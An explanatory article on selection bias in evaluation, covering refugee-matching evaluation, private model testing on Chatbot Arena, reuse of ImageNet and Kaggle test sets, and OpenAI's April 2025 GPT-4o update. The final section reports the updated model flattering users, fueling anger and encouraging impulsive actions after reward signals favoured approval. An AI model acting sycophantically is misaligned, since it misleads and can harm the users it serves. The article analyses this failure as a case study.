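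The researchers trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees and used them to assign another 1,000, repeating the evaluation 250 times. The reported gain was around 60% with the 2018 study's evaluation method and its algorithm, gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. Penalized logistic regression and random forests gave smaller false gains, but Bastani and colleagues warn that the order of the three changed under other settings.

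Ahani's team had also evaluated assignments with models trained on resampled versions of the data. In the simulation, this method left the logistic regression's bias in place and reduced the boosted trees' bias without removing it. It removed most of the random forests' bias, though not in every version of the simulation.

Importance weighting was correct on average but too noisy to settle the question. If all 43 locations were the same size, a new assignment would agree with the historical one for only about 23 of 1,000 refugees. With a third of them employed, their employment rate would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Bastani and colleagues call this the "medium data" regime, which has enough records to make a model look accurate and stable but too few to check its recommendations by weighting.

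### The reply from the refugee-matching researchers

Bastani and colleagues sent their criticism to both teams before publishing it. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) replied in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*. They returned to the real records of a large American resettlement agency, whose past assignments were unrelated to expected outcomes and therefore close to random. They evaluated the exact assignments from 2018, then repeated the analysis with newer data and a different kind of model.

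The table gives the estimated gains in percentage points, with 95% intervals. The actual employment rate was about 34% in both datasets.

| Method | Assignments from 2018 | Newer data and model |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive model alone | 13.2 | 8.4 |
| Importance weighting | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) |
| Doubly robust | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |
| Doubly robust, local version | 10.8 (1.1 to 20.6) | 8.6 (2.4 to 14.8) |

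The local version adjusts for the share of refugees recommended for each location who had actually gone there. Bansak and colleagues also varied how they estimated the historical probabilities, whether they merged small locations, and whether they assigned refugees all at once or as they arrived. Across the ten resulting analyses, the model's own estimate ranged from 6.5 to 13.2 points and the importance-weighted one from 1.6 to 20.7. Every estimate was positive, but four of the ten importance-weighted intervals included zero. The analyses are not independent, because they share many of the same refugees and outcomes.

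Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not drive the 2018 results, but the intervals support a weaker conclusion. For the 2018 assignments, the doubly robust estimate is 3.6 points below the model's, with a standard error of about 7 points. That is compatible with no overestimate, but also with one as large as the whole reported gain. The local version only narrowly excludes a gain of zero.

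Bansak and colleagues suggest that shrinkage kept their models from exaggerating gains, though they did not test this explanation. Suppose a refugee's true chance of employment is 50% in one city and 30% in another, and the model pulls its predictions towards the average, to 45% and 35%. It still picks the better city but predicts a gain of 10 percentage points instead of 20. The newer analysis used Bayesian trees, whose posterior means remain unbiased after selection if the prior is right.

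Shrinkage can make an estimated gain too small by reducing real differences between locations, or too large by creating differences that don't exist, as in the example with locations A and B. The boosted trees in the simulation also used shrinkage and still produced large false gains.

The simulation therefore shows that this way of evaluating a policy can report large, stable gains where none are possible. Bastani and colleagues say that it does not prove the real assignments ineffective. In the reply, methods that don't depend on the model's accuracy also point to a gain on real records, although its size remains very uncertain. Neither analysis uses the outcomes of refugees whom an algorithm actually placed, which would be more direct evidence.

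### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Selection also occurs when a company tests many versions of a product and releases the one with the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous answers. The site turns the votes into scores with a Bradley–Terry model. On the usual scale, a 100-point lead means a 64% chance of winning a vote.

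Developers could test unreleased models on the site under other names. Singh and colleagues counted 27 such variants that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period. The operators initially answered that they published a score only for the model a developer released, which kept developers from simply reporting their highest test score. Simon Willison, a programmer, objected on his blog that a developer can still look at all the test scores before deciding which model to release.

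How much this inflates a score is disputed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another, both from simulations. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the site, puts the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. LMArena also says that Singh and colleagues chose the spread of their simulated scores arbitrarily. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation mixed real differences between variants with random error in their scores.

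A rough calculation supports the operators' position on random error. With 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points. If the models were identical, the highest of 50 such scores would be about 14 points too high, and the highest of 27 about 13 points. For the highest of 10 identical variants to score 100 points too high, the standard error would have to be about 65 points, which corresponds to only 30 votes each. Most of an effect that large would have to come from real differences between the variants.

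LMArena argues that a benchmark should find a developer's best model. Singh and colleagues reply with another simulation, in which a developer whose models are weaker on average outranks a stronger rival by testing several variants while the rival submits only one. The winning score can then be accurate for the released model but a poor guide to which developer generally builds better models.

Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena points out that the confidence intervals overlap. Each interval extended about 21 points either way, so we would expect two identical models to differ by about 12 points on average. Publishing only the higher of the two scores would raise the published score by about 6 points on average. The experiment shows that random error within the stated interval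 can easily change a model's rank.

Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The 38-point gap is more than twice its standard error, so it probably reflects some real difference in how much users liked the answers.

Fresh votes, cast after a model's release, correct the random part of the inflation. If a model's score is 11 points too high after 3,000 test votes, another 3,000 fresh votes halve the excess, and later votes shrink it further. Leaving out the test votes would remove the excess immediately. LMArena announced that if more than 10 models had been in testing at the same time, it would mark a model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. Singh and colleagues wanted stricter rules, including requirements to publish every test score and limit private variants, for example to three at a time.

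More votes would not correct a mismatch between what voters like and what makes a model useful elsewhere. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of training data drawn from the site from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark of similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the result may not apply to human votes. If it does, the higher scores would reflect voters' real preferences, and fresh votes would confirm them.

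Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the critics work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own site. They disagree about whether access to private testing was fair. Singh and colleagues say that only some developers knew about it. LMArena says its policy had been public since March 2024 and private testing was open to any developer.

### Why reused test sets held up

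Machine-learning researchers have long selected models by their scores on the same public test sets. Two studies from 2019 found that this had done surprisingly little harm, although in theory it could do a great deal, because each new model can depend on the scores of earlier ones.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for the image-recognition benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. Models' accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 set than on the original, and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet set. The new ImageNet set has 10,000 images, so the random error in measuring one model's accuracy is only about one point, too little to explain the drop.

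The ranking of the models hardly changed on the new test images, and the gaps between them widened. On ImageNet, the new accuracy was roughly 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 percentage points, so a 10-point lead on the old test became a lead of about 11 points on the new one. On CIFAR-10, a 10-point lead became about 17 points. If researchers had merely been fitting their models to the old images, later models should have lost more of their apparent progress on the new ones.

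Recht and colleagues attribute most of the fall to a small difference in how they chose the images. For ImageNet, they asked paid workers which images showed a given object. When they chose images with the same rate of worker agreement as the original test set, average accuracy was 11.8 points below the original. When they used the images that workers selected most often, it was 2.1 points above. The comparison can't rule out a type of overfitting that makes every model's accuracy fall by the same amount, because that would leave the ranking unchanged.

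Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, provides a cleaner test. Competitors see their scores on one part of the test data, but their hidden scores on a second part determine the winner. The split is normally random, so the two parts differ only by chance. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, compared the two scores in 120 competitions.

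Kaggle scored 35,247 submissions to one competition on 249,344 public examples. If the competitors had fixed all their submissions in advance, the union bound would limit the error to about half a percentage point. If they had used every earlier score in the most harmful way possible, the error could have been on the order of √(35,247/249,344), or 38 percentage points. The public and private scores matched closely, even among the top 10% of submissions.

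Overfitting in the other competitions was usually small too, often below one percentage point of accuracy. But Roelofs and colleagues found statistical signs of mild overfitting in some of them, especially among the best submissions. The large gaps came mostly from competitions with a non-random split or a very small test set, in one case only 90 public examples. The researchers suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

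There are several possible reasons why reuse did so little harm:

- Researchers mostly react when a model beats the previous best and ignore other results, so the test set has less influence on later choices.
- Standard training methods produce only a small part of all possible models, and a uniform guarantee may hold for that part.
- Tests with many possible labels are harder to overfit.
- Models make similar mistakes, so testing another one adds less opportunity for a lucky result.

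In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), Mania, Miller and colleagues measured the last effect. They compared 66 ImageNet models and found that, on average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images. If their mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been 62%. For models fixed in advance with typical accuracy, the ordinary union bound on ImageNet's 50,000 test images already keeps the guaranteed error within one percentage point for up to 257,397 models. Allowing for similarity increases that number about fourfold. Mania and colleagues expect several of the reasons to work together, and Recht and colleagues found little evidence favoring either of the first two over the other.

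Later work has mostly agreed with this conclusion. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) also describes the lack of overfitting as a surprise, but relies on the same studies. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) adds new evidence from automated searches over training settings. It found that the search's preference for a high validation score did not lead to worse results on separate test data in about 60% of runs, but did in the rest.

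These results offer little reassurance about refugee matching. An ImageNet model labels every test image, and its score comes from comparing those labels with the correct ones, so the main risk is random error. A model that predicts how refugees would fare in other cities has to estimate outcomes that nobody observed, so it can also make systematic errors.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the updated model endorsed their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, gave a longer account.

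OpenAI trains such models by reinforcement learning on a weighted combination of reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also incorporated more recent data and changed the use of memory, meaning information about the user from earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI initially assessed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

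For example, suppose the main signal lowers the score of a flattering answer by 1 relative to an honest one, and each of three changes raises it by 0.4. The honest answer still scores higher with one or two of the changes, but with all three the flattering answer leads by 0.2, and training will favor it. Testing each change alone would not reveal this.

Before the release, OpenAI's evaluations on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, including those that tested behavior. In an A/B test, the small number of users who received the new model seemed to like it. The measures in such tests include thumbs ratings, direct comparisons between answers and patterns of use. None of the evaluations required for release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favorable user data and released the update. It later called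 this the wrong decision, added sycophancy tests to its release process, and said concerns about behavior could block a release even when the measurements looked good.

Unlike the earlier examples, the A/B test provided fresh evidence about the new policy's own answers. It still pointed in the wrong direction, probably because it measured whether users liked the answers at the time, and people often like agreeable answers. A larger test with the same measures might have given the same result with more confidence.

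This makes it hard to say whether a learned evaluator was at fault. New answers have no ratings during training, so OpenAI presumably used a model to predict them. That model may have overrated a kind of flattery that was rare in its data. Or it may have predicted the ratings correctly, in which case the error was to treat ratings as a measure of what is good for users. A uniform guarantee on the predicted ratings would help with the first problem but not the second. The weights on the signals could have been wrong even if every signal was accurate, and the changes to memory or data could have contributed without any error in the rewards.

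OpenAI changed all these things in one release, and its account includes no measurements that would separate their effects. To separate them, the company would have to retrain the model with each change left out in turn and measure sycophancy in every version. It would also have to compare predicted and actual ratings for the final model's answers, and check both against a measure of users' longer-term interests. Even then, the results would explain only one failure, and would not measure how often similar evaluations had approved good updates or bad ones that nobody noticed.
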